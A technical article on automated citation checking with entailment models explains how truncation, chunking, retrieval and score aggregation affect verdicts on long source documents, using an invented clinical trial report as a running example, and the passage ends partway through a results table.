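# Checking citations to long documents with entailment models: truncation, chunking and score aggregation

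## How an entailment model checks a citation, and why long sources are a problem

A citation checker takes a claim and the document cited for it and decides whether the document supports the claim. Developers of systems that write answers with references use these checkers to measure how often the references support the answers, because human checking is slow and expensive. Many checkers are built around an entailment model, a classifier trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the first establishes the second. Researchers trained and tested these models mostly on short texts, often a sentence or two, but cited sources can run to thousands of words. This difference in length causes most of the problems with checking long sources.

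### Claim, premise, label and score

The claim, which entailment researchers call the hypothesis, is the statement that carries the citation. The premise is the source text that the model receives. A standard entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, assigns the pair one of three labels. "Entailment" means that anyone who accepts the premise has to accept the claim, "contradiction" means that the premise rules the claim out, and "neutral" covers everything else.

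Two sentences can share nearly all their words and still be labeled neutral. An example is the first pair in the copy of MNLI, a common training set of about 393,000 pairs, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The premise is that cream skimming has two basic dimensions, product and geography, and the second sentence is that product and geography make cream skimming work. The label is neutral because cream skimming could have those two dimensions without working because of them. In citation checking, neutral and contradiction both mean that the premise does not support the claim.

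The model computes a probability for each label, and the probability of "entailment" serves as the entailment score. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, a comparison of twelve automatic methods for catching factual inconsistencies, used the score in this way, with the source as the premise and the generated text as the claim. To get from a score to a verdict, the checker needs a decision threshold, and it accepts the claim when the score reaches that value. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, a re-examination of five checkers, set the threshold at 0.5. Where a dataset had separate development data, Honovich and colleagues instead picked the threshold that gave the highest value of

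√(share of supported texts accepted × share of unsupported texts rejected).

This rule gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight. An editor who minds missing a bad citation more than raising a false alarm would want a higher threshold.

The following invented example recurs throughout. Somebody cites a clinical trial report of 12,000 tokens, or roughly 9,000 words, for the claim "the drug cut relapses by 40%". About 400 tokens in, the report describes an interim analysis in which patients on the drug had 40% fewer relapses than patients on placebo. About 11,000 tokens in, it describes the final analysis, which did not confirm the interim result. An entailment model that receives only the early passage as its premise will probably give the claim a high score, say 0.9. If it receives only the late passage, it will probably give a low score, since that passage contains no figure. A person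 who reads the whole report would reject the claim.

### The standard behind the verdict

The checker approximates a human judgement that Rashkin and colleagues defined as "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024), a benchmark for answering questions about long documents, describes the test as whether the claim is true with "according to this source" in front of it.

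The source has to support everything in the claim. If the sentence were "the drug cut relapses by 40% and was well tolerated", and the report contained nothing about tolerability, the citation would fail even if the report supported the 40% figure. Under AIS, partial support does not count as support, and it does not matter whether the claim is true outside the source. Honovich and colleagues likewise treat a claim that is true but absent from the source as inconsistent with the source. The claim also has to make sense alone. "It cut relapses by 40%" can't be checked until someone replaces "it" with the name of the drug, and Godbole and Jia note that most checkers leave this to a separate, earlier step.

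AIS concerns whether the source supports a claim, while an entailment model tests whether a premise entails it. The difference doesn't matter when the source is a single paragraph, because that paragraph is the premise. It matters for the trial report, where the interim passage can entail a claim that the report as a whole does not support.

### Origins in short passages

For *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues collected eleven datasets in which people had judged whether a text was consistent with its source. In six of them, the median source had fewer than 50 tokens, counted roughly as words. The highest median, for a set of news articles, was 550. The researchers fine-tuned a large language model, T5-11B, on a difficult entailment dataset called ANLI, and it was among the best methods. Its average ROC AUC was 81.5, meaning that, on average, a randomly chosen consistent text had an 81.5% chance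 of scoring higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing would give 50%.

Even at this scale, the three best methods all did worse once the source passed 200 tokens. The decline was modest, and the authors were surprised that the entailment model's AUC stayed above 82.5 in their longest group, sources of more than 500 tokens. But the trial report's opening pages end at about that length, so the result gives little guidance about the other 11,000 tokens.

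The entailment model that the team released differs slightly from the one in the paper. According to its Hugging Face model card, *t5 xxl true nli mixture*, it was trained on six other datasets instead of ANLI, and it outputs only "1" for entailment or "0" for no entailment. One of the six is MNLI, and the longest premise in the hosted copy has about 1,820 characters, perhaps 300 words. Three others, FEVER, PAWS and VitaminC, are also among the *TRUE* test sets, where their median sources are 44, 21 and 26 tokens long. The model has therefore had very few training examples that require finding one relevant sentence among several hundred irrelevant ones.

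It still became the usual tool, largely through ALCE, a benchmark for grading answers with references that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. ALCE has two citation metrics. Citation recall measures whether a statement's sources support it. The checker joins all the cited passages into one premise, and the statement scores 1 if the model finds entailment and 0 otherwise. Citation precision checks for unnecessary citations. A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the statement and the remaining passages together still do.

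Gao and colleagues then had people judge the same citations. The checker's verdicts matched theirs in 85.1% of cases on recall and 77.6% on precision. Much of the shortfall on precision comes from partial support. If one passage backs half of a statement and two others together back all of it, a human reader accepts the first citation, but the metric flags it as irrelevant because the entailment model has no output for partial support. The human judges accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE flagged as irrelevant. Selecting answers by the checker's own score also inflated that score. On one dataset, recall rose to 83.9% by the metric and to 79.3% by human judgement.

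These agreement figures were measured on short premises. Gao and colleagues divided their sources into 100-word passages and allowed at most three citations per statement, so the model rarely received much more than 300 words. They chose short passages partly because people can verify them easily, and they noted that commercial systems such as Bing Chat cited entire web pages. *ALiiCE* (2024), a later method for grading citations within sentences, includes a case in which the combined passages were still too long for the entailment model, so some evidence may have been lost.

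Buchmann and colleagues also tested the same model on short evidence, giving it a few paragraphs that a search step had picked out instead of the full documents. Its verdicts matched their own 79% of the time for answers about scientific papers, 83% for Wikipedia articles and 79% for US government reports. Roughly one verdict in five was therefore wrong even with short evidence.

### What systems cite now

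Deep-research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report with inline references, cite whole pages, reports and papers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions and graded each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the stronger commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the factual check. Testing a link only required fetching the page, but a language model judged topic and factual support, and the factual check was calibrated on just 50 to 100 manually reviewed judgements. The exact percentages for topic and factual support should therefore be treated with some caution, though the gap is wide enough that even considerable grading error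 would not remove it. Since a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim, a person or a model has to read the page to check.

Whether an entailment model can do so depends on its input limit, the maximum number of tokens that it can accept, or that its user has set it to accept, in one pass. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and English prose has about four tokens for every three words. Godbole and Jia give the limit for MiniCheck-FlanT5, a popular small checker, as 500 tokens of document text. Honovich and colleagues set their model's limit to 2,048 tokens, including both the source text and the claim.

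The documents are much longer. The table lists average word counts from the datasets that Buchmann and colleagues assembled, converted to tokens at the rate above. It also includes the invented report.

| Document | Words | Tokens (approx.) | Share within 500 tokens | Share within 2,048 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | 1,700 | 2,300 | 22% | 90% |
| Scientific paper | 3,900 | 5,200 | 10% | 39% |
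| Wikipedia article | 4,700 | 6,300 | 8% | 33% |
| US government report | 8,500 | 11,300 | 4% | 18% |
| Trial report (invented) | 9,000 | 12,000 | 4% | 17% |

A contract nearly fits into the larger window. For the government report, four fifths of the text lies outside even that.

### Two errors and four ways to handle a long source

A checker can make two kinds of error, both judged against the whole document even if the model received only part of it. A wrong pass is accepting a claim that the document does not support, and a wrong rejection is rejecting a claim that it does support. For example, a report might give an interim 40% fall in relapses at one end and state at the other that the fall did not hold up in the final analysis. A model that receives only the part with the interim figure could wrongly pass the claim "the drug cut relapses by 40%". The claim "an interim 40% fall in relapses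 did not hold up in the final analysis" is true to the report, but it could be wrongly rejected because neither part fully supports it alone.

A single accuracy figure can hide which kind of error a checker makes more often. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to expert questions, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo wrongly rejected 32% of the supported claims and wrongly accepted 47% of the unsupported ones. Another checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had the same average of the two rates, but the rates were nearly reversed.

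A checker can handle a source that exceeds the input limit in four ways. The simplest is truncation, which keeps the beginning and drops the rest. With a 500-token limit, the model's input includes the interim result but nothing after it, so the 40% claim passes. Newer models are also given truncated sources. Onweller and colleagues, for example, kept the first 5,000 characters of each page, about 800 words, when they checked topical relevance.

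The checker can also cut the document into chunks, contiguous pieces that the model scores one at a time, and then combine the scores. The trial report makes 24 chunks of 500 tokens each. The model reads every word, but never the interim and final results together. The verdict also depends on how the checker combines the 24 scores. If it takes the highest, the interim chunk's score can be enough for the claim to pass, whatever the other chunks score.

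Retrieval saves work by scoring only the few passages that a search step ranks closest to the claim. In the trial report, the search may rank the interim passage higher because it shares "relapses" and "40%" with the claim. The late passage has almost no wording in common with the claim, so it may never reach the model.

The remaining option is to check the claim against the whole document, with either an entailment model built for full documents or a general language model prompted to judge the claim. This became practical only as input limits grew. Buchmann and colleagues report that they rose from under 2,000 tokens in early large language models to 128,000 in a version of GPT-4, enough to fit the trial report ten times. Both passages are then in the premise, but the model still has to connect a sentence near the end with a figure 10,600 tokens earlier, and a larger input limit does not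 guarantee that it will.

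## Finding out what the checker reads: truncation

Of the four ways to handle a long source, truncation is the easiest to adopt by accident. One setting in the software that prepares text for the model turns it on, and the checker then returns a normal-looking score even though the model has not read most of the document. You can usually find out how much it did read by checking a few settings and doing some subtraction.

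### How much of the source fits

The source shares the input limit with the claim and with a few special tokens, the markers that show the model where each text starts and stops. That leaves

source tokens read = input limit − claim tokens − special tokens.

Many entailment models have a limit of 512 tokens. With a 30-token claim and 3 special tokens, 479 tokens remain for the source, which is 4% of the 12,000-token trial report. The interim analysis starts about 400 tokens in, so it just fits. A 100-token claim would leave only 409 tokens for the source, cutting off most of the interim analysis. The length of the claim can therefore change how much of the source the model reads.

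For a real document, the token count has to come from the model's own tokenizer, the component that converts text into tokens, because tokenizers split words differently. The tokenizer should run on the source alone, with truncation off. The number of special tokens also varies by model. In Hugging Face's library for running language models, the source file *tokenization utils base* has a method that returns this number, and the library subtracts it from the model's limit to find how many tokens are left for a pair of texts.

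Another check is to convert the model's input tokens back into text and read where the source stops. Nasheed did this in *How to ensure that tokenizers never truncate partial words?* with a sentence about liking xylophones, and the decoded text ended in "xylo". A figure such as 1,250 could lose its last digits in the same way.

### What the tokenizer drops

Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation lists the truncation options for a pair of texts. The table applies them to the trial report and a 30-token claim, with a limit of 512 tokens.

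| Setting | What the tokenizer shortens | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `longest_first`, or `True` | The longer text, one token at a time | 479 tokens of the report and the whole claim |
| `only_first` | The first text | The same, if the report comes first |
| `only_second` | The second text | The same, if the report comes second |
| `False` (the default) | Nothing | All 12,033 tokens go on to the model |

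If the two texts are in the wrong order, `only_first` or `only_second` would have to remove 11,521 tokens from a 30-token claim, which is impossible.

The `longest_first` option is safe for short claims but not for long ones. Suppose the claim is a 300-token paragraph. The tokenizer cuts the report to 300 tokens, then trims both texts until they fit, at about 255 tokens each, so the claim loses its last 45 tokens. If those tokens contain the paragraph's only unsupported statement, the model never receives it and the paragraph can pass.

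A separate setting, `truncation_side`, determines whether the tokenizer cuts the end of a text ("right") or the beginning ("left"). Switching to "left" wouldn't help with the trial report, because the model would read only the last 479 tokens, from about token 11,521 onwards, and miss both the interim analysis and the final one at about token 11,000.

These options protect the claim only if the tokenizer receives the claim and the source as two separate texts. Some checkers join them into one string, so the tokenizer cannot shorten the source alone. If the document comes first, cutting from the right removes the claim, and the model produces a verdict from the document's opening pages alone. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, trained an entailment model called SENTLI whose input starts with the claim,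 so cutting from the right removes only source text.

Software for running large language models may cut text differently. According to a forum answer, *Does vLLM support token truncation?*, the vLLM server can shorten a prompt only by keeping its last tokens. This keeps a claim at the end but may remove the instructions and the start of the document. Cohere's chat service for developers has an automatic setting that cuts by relevance instead of position. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* explains that the setting breaks documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the rest fits. This is closer to retrieval than to truncation, and it carries the same risk for the 40% claim.

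### Why there is often no warning

Hugging Face's library does not truncate by default, but *tokenization utils base* shows that setting only a maximum length activates `longest_first` truncation. Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation* guide notes that requesting truncation does nothing if the model has no stated maximum and the developer sets none. One *tokenizer config* file on the site lists a maximum of 512 in one field and about 10³⁰ in another. The library uses the second field, so a developer who read only the first would expect truncation that does not happen.

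The library warns about sequences that exceed the model's maximum length only when truncation is off and the tokenizer has cut nothing. Another program may then shorten the input. In *Token indices sequence length is too long*, a thread on the support forum for the annotation tool Prodigy, a respondent explains that users see the warning but no error because the software shortens long inputs before they reach the model. The respondent adds that users can probably ignore the warning if it is rare. That may be reasonable for annotation, but in a citation checker, each warning could mean that the model never received the end of a source.

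The tokenizer returns the text it removed only if the developer requests it. For a pair of texts truncated under `longest_first`, the current library raises an error if the developer does so. In 2021 it only logged a warning that the list of removed tokens would be empty "even if some tokens have been removed". NDugar asked about this warning in *What does this warning mean?* A developer who saw the empty list and missed the warning would have concluded that everything fitted.

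It is safest for the checker to count the source tokens itself and store the share of them it read next to each verdict. A rejection after reading 4% of a source is much weaker evidence than a rejection after reading all of it. The entailment score can't distinguish the two, because the model can return "neutral" with high confidence in both cases.

### Wrong rejections and wrong passes

If the evidence for a claim lies beyond the cut, the checker will usually reject the claim wrongly. For example, the report supports the claim "the final analysis did not confirm the interim fall in relapses" at about token 11,000. The model receives only the first 479 tokens, which mention an interim fall but no final analysis, so it should label the claim "neutral". That label is correct for the text the model received, but it is a mistake to apply it to the whole report.

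When a document corrects or qualifies a statement after the truncation point, the checker wrongly passes a claim based on the uncorrected statement, as with the 40% claim. This can also happen when an abstract states a result broadly and a later section restricts it to one group of patients, or when the second clause of a contract grants a right that the thirtieth mostly removes.

A larger input limit helps only if it lets the model read the relevant passage. At a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model reads about 2,015 tokens of the report, and at 8,192 it reads about 8,159. Its verdicts on these two claims are wrong at both limits, so a test on them would show no improvement even from a sixteenfold increase.

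Wrong rejections are probably much more common than wrong passes. If supporting passages were spread evenly through the trial report, 96% of them would lie outside the window. The true share is lower because real citations tend to draw on abstracts and opening paragraphs. Even so, a wrong pass requires a less common arrangement, with apparent support early in the document and the correction late. Wrong passes are harder to catch, though, because an editor who reviews only the rejected citations will find many of the wrong rejections but none of the wrong passes.

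Truncation does little harm when a claim has no support anywhere in the source, because the model correctly rejects the claim. A test set made up mostly of invented claims will therefore make a truncating checker look good.

### The DocNLI result

One published comparison seems to show that truncation costs nothing. Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021), in *DocNLI*, built a dataset of more than a million pairs to train and test entailment models on premises longer than a sentence. They compared RoBERTa-large, which reads at most 512 tokens, with Longformer-base, a relative of RoBERTa that can take up to 4,096. The measure was F1, which combines the share of accepted pairs that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving pairs that the model accepted. On the test set RoBERTa-large scored 0.612 and Longformer-base 0.444, while random guessing scored 0.199. (The figure of 0.613 that Schuster and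 colleagues give for RoBERTa-large is for a test set without one of the five datasets that make up DocNLI.)

Yin and colleagues were surprised, and suspected they had lacked the computing power to find good settings for Longformer. They also ran it with a limit of about 1,300 tokens instead of 4,096, and used its smaller "base" version because the large one needed too much memory. The comparison therefore varied model size as well as input length.

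Two other results in the paper suggest that the extra text was not the problem. Longformer generally did better when the researchers gave it more tokens. RoBERTa-large also beat Longformer when both were trained on two datasets of short premises, where the input limit makes no difference. Its accuracy was 95.1% against 92.2% on one and 94.0% against 92.0% on the other. RoBERTa-large was the stronger model, but that may not explain the whole gap on DocNLI, because the gaps on the short datasets are much smaller and accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable.

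Truncation also had little chance to lower scores on this dataset. Most of the premises have fewer than 150 words and fit within 512 tokens. The long ones are mostly news articles, and reporters usually put the main facts first. In the largest news collection, the training articles average 766 words, or about 1,000 tokens. DocNLI's claims average about 99 tokens, which leaves RoBERTa-large roughly 410 tokens for the article, or 40% of it. Many of these claims are summaries of the article, and a summary of a news story draws heavily on its opening. Yin and colleagues found no clear change in scores once a pair exceeded 450 words, and they attributed this to truncation. The result is also consistent with the rest of the article adding little, because otherwise scores should have kept falling as more of it was cut off.

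The false claims were also easy to spot. The researchers made them by replacing eight words, five names or other entities, or a whole sentence in a real summary. A model can reject the summary by catching just one replacement, and it has a fair chance of finding one in the opening 40%. The researchers checked 200 altered summaries by hand and found that none was true.

Citations usually carry shorter claims, and for those DocNLI itself gives a different answer. Schuster and colleagues looked at the 5,932 test pairs whose claim had no more than 20 tokens. SENTLI did well on them even when the premise was much longer than anything in its training data, but its score dropped sharply at about the length where truncation began. For premises over 512 tokens its F1 was 0.21, close to what random guessing scores on the full test set. (It did better when the researchers split the premise into sentences.)

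Contracts are even harder to check. The agreements in ContractNLI, a dataset of legal documents with short claims about them, average 2,409 tokens, so a model with a 512-token limit reads about a fifth of the average contract. The clause that settles a claim, such as one about returning confidential documents, may be anywhere in the contract. Schuster and colleagues report that such a model performs poorly on this dataset, but they don't give a score.

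A scientific paper's abstract partly serves as a summary, like a news story's first paragraph, but many citations are for a particular number or method that the abstract leaves out. For example, the first 479 tokens of the *DocNLI* paper end in the introduction, and its F1 scores, which seem to favor truncation, appear several pages later. A checker with a 512-token limit would probably reject a citation of the paper for those scores.

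### Caps in published checkers and benchmarks

Developers often mention a limit on source length only in a parameter description or a single phrase of the methods section. The table lists some of these limits and the share of the trial report that each would cover in one pass.

| Checker or benchmark | Cap on source text | Share of the trial report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCheck-FlanT5 | 500 tokens | 4% |
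| citeformer, default setting | 512 tokens, shared with the claim | 4% |
| Onweller and colleagues, topic check | 5,000 characters | 9% |
| T5-11B in *TRUE* | 2,048 tokens, shared with the claim | 17% |
| Onweller and colleagues, factual check | None stated | Unknown |

citeformer is a Python package that checks each citation in a generated text with a DeBERTa entailment model. It can split a long source into overlapping windows, but this is off by default because, as its developers explain, taking the highest score from many windows accepts too many unrelated claims. Their documentation is inconsistent about the default. The code signature and most of the text have splitting off, and one parameter description has it on. The same description puts the cut at 400 source tokens plus the claim, while other passages describe a 512-token limit for the whole input.

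For the trial report, this difference could decide the verdict. With 479 tokens, the model receives the interim result and the 40% claim passes. With 400, the text stops roughly where the interim passage begins, and the claim fails. That verdict is correct, but the model reaches it without seeing the final analysis. A user can check whether splitting is on by printing the loaded model's `chunk_premise` attribute, and can find the cut by inspecting the tokens as described above.

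citeformer can get around truncation only if the system that wrote the answer also supplies the passage it relied on, as Anthropic's Citations API does. It then uses that passage as the premise instead of the document. This helps when the evidence is deep in a long source, but it wouldn't help with the 40% claim if the supplied passage were the interim result.

In a benchmark, an undisclosed cap on how much text the checker reads can affect the scores of the systems under test. For the topic check by Onweller and colleagues, the cut is probably harmless because the start of a page usually makes its subject clear. The factual check is more sensitive because it scores a citation as 0 if the facts are contradicted, absent or uncertain, and a fact that appears only after the cut would count as absent. The paper gives no cap for this check, and the judge may well have received full pages. If it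 didn't, truncation lowered the reported pass rates of 39% to 77%, most of all for the systems that cited the longest pages.

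## Cutting the document into chunks

When a checker scores a document in chunks, the model reads the whole document, including the end that truncation would drop. The developer chooses where to cut, how long the chunks are, whether they overlap, and whether to score all of them or only those a search step selects. These choices determine which sentences the model can read together. No setting lets a small entailment model read the trial report's interim and final analyses together. But many claims have all their evidence in one place, and for those the settings can determine the verdict.

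### Where to cut

A chunk can be a sentence, a paragraph or a window of fixed length. Single sentences are closest to the premises in most entailment training data. Paragraphs keep together the sentences that the writer grouped, but a long one may exceed the input limit. Fixed windows always fit, but they can start or stop mid-sentence. A common compromise is to fill each chunk with whole sentences until the next one would go over the limit. Godbole and Jia describe this approach for checkers with short input limits. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also used it in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, a study of whether summaries represent their sources evenly.

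Even a cut between sentences can separate a sentence from the context it needs. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), which presents a method for tracing unsupported claims through several stages of AI writing, gives the example of a text that introduces John's job at Company A and then continues "He later worked at Company B." If the cut falls between the two sentences, the second chunk no longer shows who "he" is. Losing a heading can cause a similar problem. In one of the paper's error cases, a language model selected the right line about Nike's falling clothing sales but left out the heading "North America" several lines above it, and the checker rejected a true claim about North America. Repeating the section heading at the top of every chunk adds a few tokens and should prevent some of these errors.

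Overlapping the windows protects short passages from being split. If each window has w tokens and starts s tokens (the stride) after the previous one, any passage of up to w − s + 1 tokens fits whole into at least one window. With w = 400 and s = 300, this covers passages of up to 101 tokens, or three to four sentences. Without overlap, a 60-token passage at a random position has about a 15% chance of straddling a boundary. The interim analysis in the trial report starts about 400 tokens in, close to the first boundary, so a cut there could easily separate the figure from the words that identify it as interim. An overlapping window from token 300 to token 700 would keep them together.

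### Model calls per claim

For a document of L tokens that is longer than one window, the number of windows is

⌈(L − w) / s⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the trial report, with w = 400 and s = 300, (12,000 − 400) / 300 is 38.7, which rounds up to 39, so there are 40 windows. Without overlap, s is also 400 and there are 30. The model has to run once per window for each claim, so an answer with 20 claims that cite reports of this length needs 800 calls with overlap and 600 without.

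The table gives the cost of checking one 30-token claim, with 3 special tokens per call and sentences of about 20 words.

| How the trial report is cut | Model calls | Tokens processed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single sentences | 450 | 26,900 |
| 100 words | 90 | 15,000 |
| 400 tokens, overlapping by 100 | 40 | 17,200 |
| 400 tokens, no overlap | 30 | 13,000 |
| 1,000 tokens, no overlap | 12 | 12,400 |

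Scoring single sentences more than doubles the amount of text, because every call includes the claim again.

Splitting the claims into separate facts multiplies the number of checks further. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the small checkers of that name, describes biographies of 110 to 150 words that each contain 26 to 41 facts. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 entailment checks. If each document were as long as the trial report and had 40 windows, one short biography would need 5,200 to 8,200 calls. *MiniCheck* also found that splitting sentences into facts did not consistently make the verdicts more accurate. The average score rose by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and fell by 1.4 for MiniCheck-FlanT5, while the cost went up two to four times.

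The cost of making 40 calls per claim depends on the model. The same researchers put the cost of checking a test set of 13,000 claims at $0.24 with MiniCheck-FlanT5 and $107 with GPT-4. At those rates, 40 calls would cost less than a tenth of a cent with the small model and about 33 cents with GPT-4. These estimates are rough because the prices date from 2024 and the test documents varied in length, but the difference is large enough to explain why developers usually pair chunking with small models.

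### Short chunks or long ones

Short chunks are closer in length to the premises that entailment models are trained on. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) reports that premises in widely used training sets average between 16 and 80 tokens. A 400-token chunk is at least five times as long as these averages, and most of its sentences are usually unrelated to the claim. A supporting sentence that would score highly by itself may therefore score lower inside a long chunk.

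Short chunks can split up evidence, which often spans several sentences. Zhang and colleagues matched summary sentences to source sentences by shared words, and estimated that between 18% and 48% of the summary sentences drew on more than one source sentence, depending on the dataset. For US government reports, the matched sentences spanned 15 or more sentences in 64% of these cases. At 20 words a sentence, 15 sentences fill a 400-token chunk. Shared words are an imperfect guide to support, and summaries probably combine more material than a typical cited claim does. Still, even 400-token chunks would split much of this scattered evidence.

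Li and colleagues tested the trade-off with a RoBERTa-large model trained on MNLI. They took summary sentences that two language models had written from sets of tweets, reviews and news articles, and measured how often the entailment model identified each sentence's source document.

| Longest premise | GPT-3.5 summaries | Llama2-7b summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence | 80.0% | 72.5% |
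| 50 words | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| 100 words | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| 200 words | 87.4% | 78.8% |
| 400 words | 71.6% | 64.2% |

Chunks of 100 to 200 words worked about equally well, and chunks of 400 words did much worse. The true effect on long texts is probably larger than these averages, because three of the five datasets consist of tweets or reviews that average 40 words or fewer, and cutting those changes little. Truncation, as well as dilution, may explain part of the drop at 400 words, since that length is about 530 tokens, which is more than RoBERTa-large accepts. The test also relied on the summaries being mostly accurate, and it had no set of false claims to reject. It therefore shows which lengths help a model recognize support, but not which lengths let more unsupported claims through.

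### How four checkers choose the premise

Four methods from 2023 and 2024 handle the trade-off differently. According to Metropolitansky and Larson, AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) cuts the document into chunks of about 350 tokens and computes the probability that each chunk entails the claim. The trial report would take 35 calls to the model, which is RoBERTa-large trained on 4.7 million examples.

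SCALE uses somewhat longer chunks and a different kind of model. Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, gave Flan-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions, a 512-token chunk and asked it whether the chunk implied the claim. They then compared the scores that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next word:

entailment score = e^(Yes score) / (e^(Yes score) + e^(No score)).

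The highest score of any chunk becomes the score for the document. The trial report would take 24 calls.

*MiniCheck* focuses on training the model to combine sentences within a chunk. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when taken together, and it then wrote a document that included all of these pairs. Leaving out one sentence of a pair usually produced a document that no longer supported the claim. The model trained on both versions, so it could not do well by finding one sentence that resembled the claim. These training documents average 164 to 189 words, depending on the method used to make them, which is less than half the length of the 500-token chunks that MiniCheck-FlanT5 reads. *MiniCheck* also assumes that a single document supports each true claim. If a checker cuts the document into chunks, a single chunk must then support the claim.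 A later, larger version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, takes chunks of about 32,000 tokens and could read the trial report in one call.

InfUsE, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, has no fixed chunk length. It assembles a new premise for each claim from sentences anywhere in the document:

1. The entailment model scores every sentence in the document against the claim in both directions, sentence to claim and claim to sentence.
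2. InfUsE adds the two scores and ranks the sentences.
3. It puts the top sentence into the premise, then the next, and runs the model again after each addition.
4. When the probability of "neutral" stops falling, it goes back to the previous premise and uses the entailment score from there.

The reverse direction is there for partial support. A sentence that backs only half of a claim doesn't entail the claim, but the claim may well entail the sentence. InfUsE also splits long claims first, and one of the authors' examples shows why. A summary sentence combined Lufthansa's legal challenge against a pilots' strike with the number of flights at risk, and the source sentence about the legal challenge scored only 0.37 against it. Against the legal challenge alone, the same sentence scored 7.81. (The researchers rescaled the scores for readability.)

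InfUsE probably wouldn't put the interim and final analyses into one premise for the 40% claim, although it can join distant sentences. It ranks sentences by entailment, so a sentence that undermines the claim would get a low score in both directions, and the process could stop before reaching it. InfUsE also needs many model calls, with 900 to rank the trial report's 450 sentences and more to build the premise.

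Metropolitansky and Larson compared three of these checkers on two hard tests. One used claims about whole books averaging 118,000 tokens, and the other used claims about a collection of 1,479 news articles. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Guessing would give 50%.

| Checker | Premise | Books | News |
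| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Chunks of about 32,000 tokens | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| AlignScore | Chunks of about 350 tokens | 67.5% | 62.7% |
| InfUsE | Selected sentences | 59.5% | 50.1% |

These results don't establish that longer chunks work better, because the models also differ greatly in size. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B has about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while AlignScore has 355 million and InfUsE ran on a model with 59 million. InfUsE's result on news comes from rejecting almost every claim, including 99.7% of the supported ones. On books, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored only 1.5 points higher than AlignScore, although it is about 20 times the size and read chunks about 90 times as long.

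### What tests of chunk length found

Lattimer and colleagues ran a fairer test, using the same model, SCALE, throughout and changing only the chunk length. They checked summary sentences against 52 television scripts that averaged about 6,000 tokens. As the chunks grew to 1,000 tokens, accuracy rose sharply and run time fell sharply. Calibration, the match between a score and the actual chance that the claim is supported, was much worse with chunks under 400 tokens than with those of 500 to 1,000. Poor calibration matters to anyone who uses a fixed threshold such as 0.5. The researchers processed one input at a time, which slows short chunks most, so a checker that scores chunks in batches would probably save less time by lengthening them.

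This result and the one for RoBERTa-large, which did best with 100 to 200 words, can both be right because the models and texts differ. Flan-T5 was trained on a wide range of tasks, many of them with longer inputs than an MNLI premise. The texts differ in how they spread out evidence. A line of television dialogue averages about 20 tokens, and annotators marked about five relevant lines for a supported summary sentence, so a short chunk will often miss some of them. A news report tends to state a fact in one or two sentences. A chunk length taken from a paper may therefore not suit a different model or type of document.

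More recently, Metropolitansky and Larson tested batch sizes for a language model that picks out the sentences bearing on a claim and leaves the verdict to a later step. They tried batches of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 sentences. Balanced accuracy was highest with 40 sentences on news (85.6%) and with 160 on books (82.1%). They attribute the difference to news articles stating facts compactly while novels spread them out, so that book claims need more context. They also suggest that very long batches cause the model to overlook evidence.

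The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The reported percentages imply only 31 unsupported claims in the book sample, and the best and worst batch sizes differ by four of them. On news, accuracy dropped to 76.0% at 80 sentences and recovered to 82.7% at 160, which looks more like noise than a trend. The test does suggest that a capable language model can work with much larger chunks than a small entailment model can. Forty sentences of 20 words come to more than 1,000 tokens, and no batch size made accuracy collapse. Small checkers still need smaller chunks, and Godbole and Jia found that a checker with a long input limit accepted fewer claims when it was forced to use 500-token chunks.

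### Retrieving passages before scoring

Retrieval reduces the number of chunks to score. Usually an embedding model turns the claim and every chunk into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. The checker then keeps the k chunks closest to the claim. With k = 5, checking a claim against the trial report takes 5 entailment calls instead of 40. The checker can reuse the chunk embeddings for every other claim that cites the report.

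*ORION Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial checker from the company Deepchecks that sizes its chunks so that the retrieved ones fit into a 512-token window along with the claim. Gerner and colleagues acknowledge that such a small window may force a low k, the number of chunks retrieved, and make it less likely that the search finds the right chunk. A 60-token claim and 3 special tokens leave 449 tokens, which is enough for five chunks of 89 tokens or ten of 44. If only five are retrieved, the checker misses a decisive chunk that ranks sixth. Gerner and colleagues did not measure how often the search missed the right chunk.

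Metropolitansky and Larson provide some indirect evidence. They retrieved 5, 15 or 25 chunks for each claim and had GPT-4o judge the claim against all of them together.

| Chunks retrieved | Supported claims accepted (books) | Unsupported claims rejected (books) | Supported claims accepted (news) | Unsupported claims rejected (news) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 71.7% | 61.3% | 87.4% | 54.5% |
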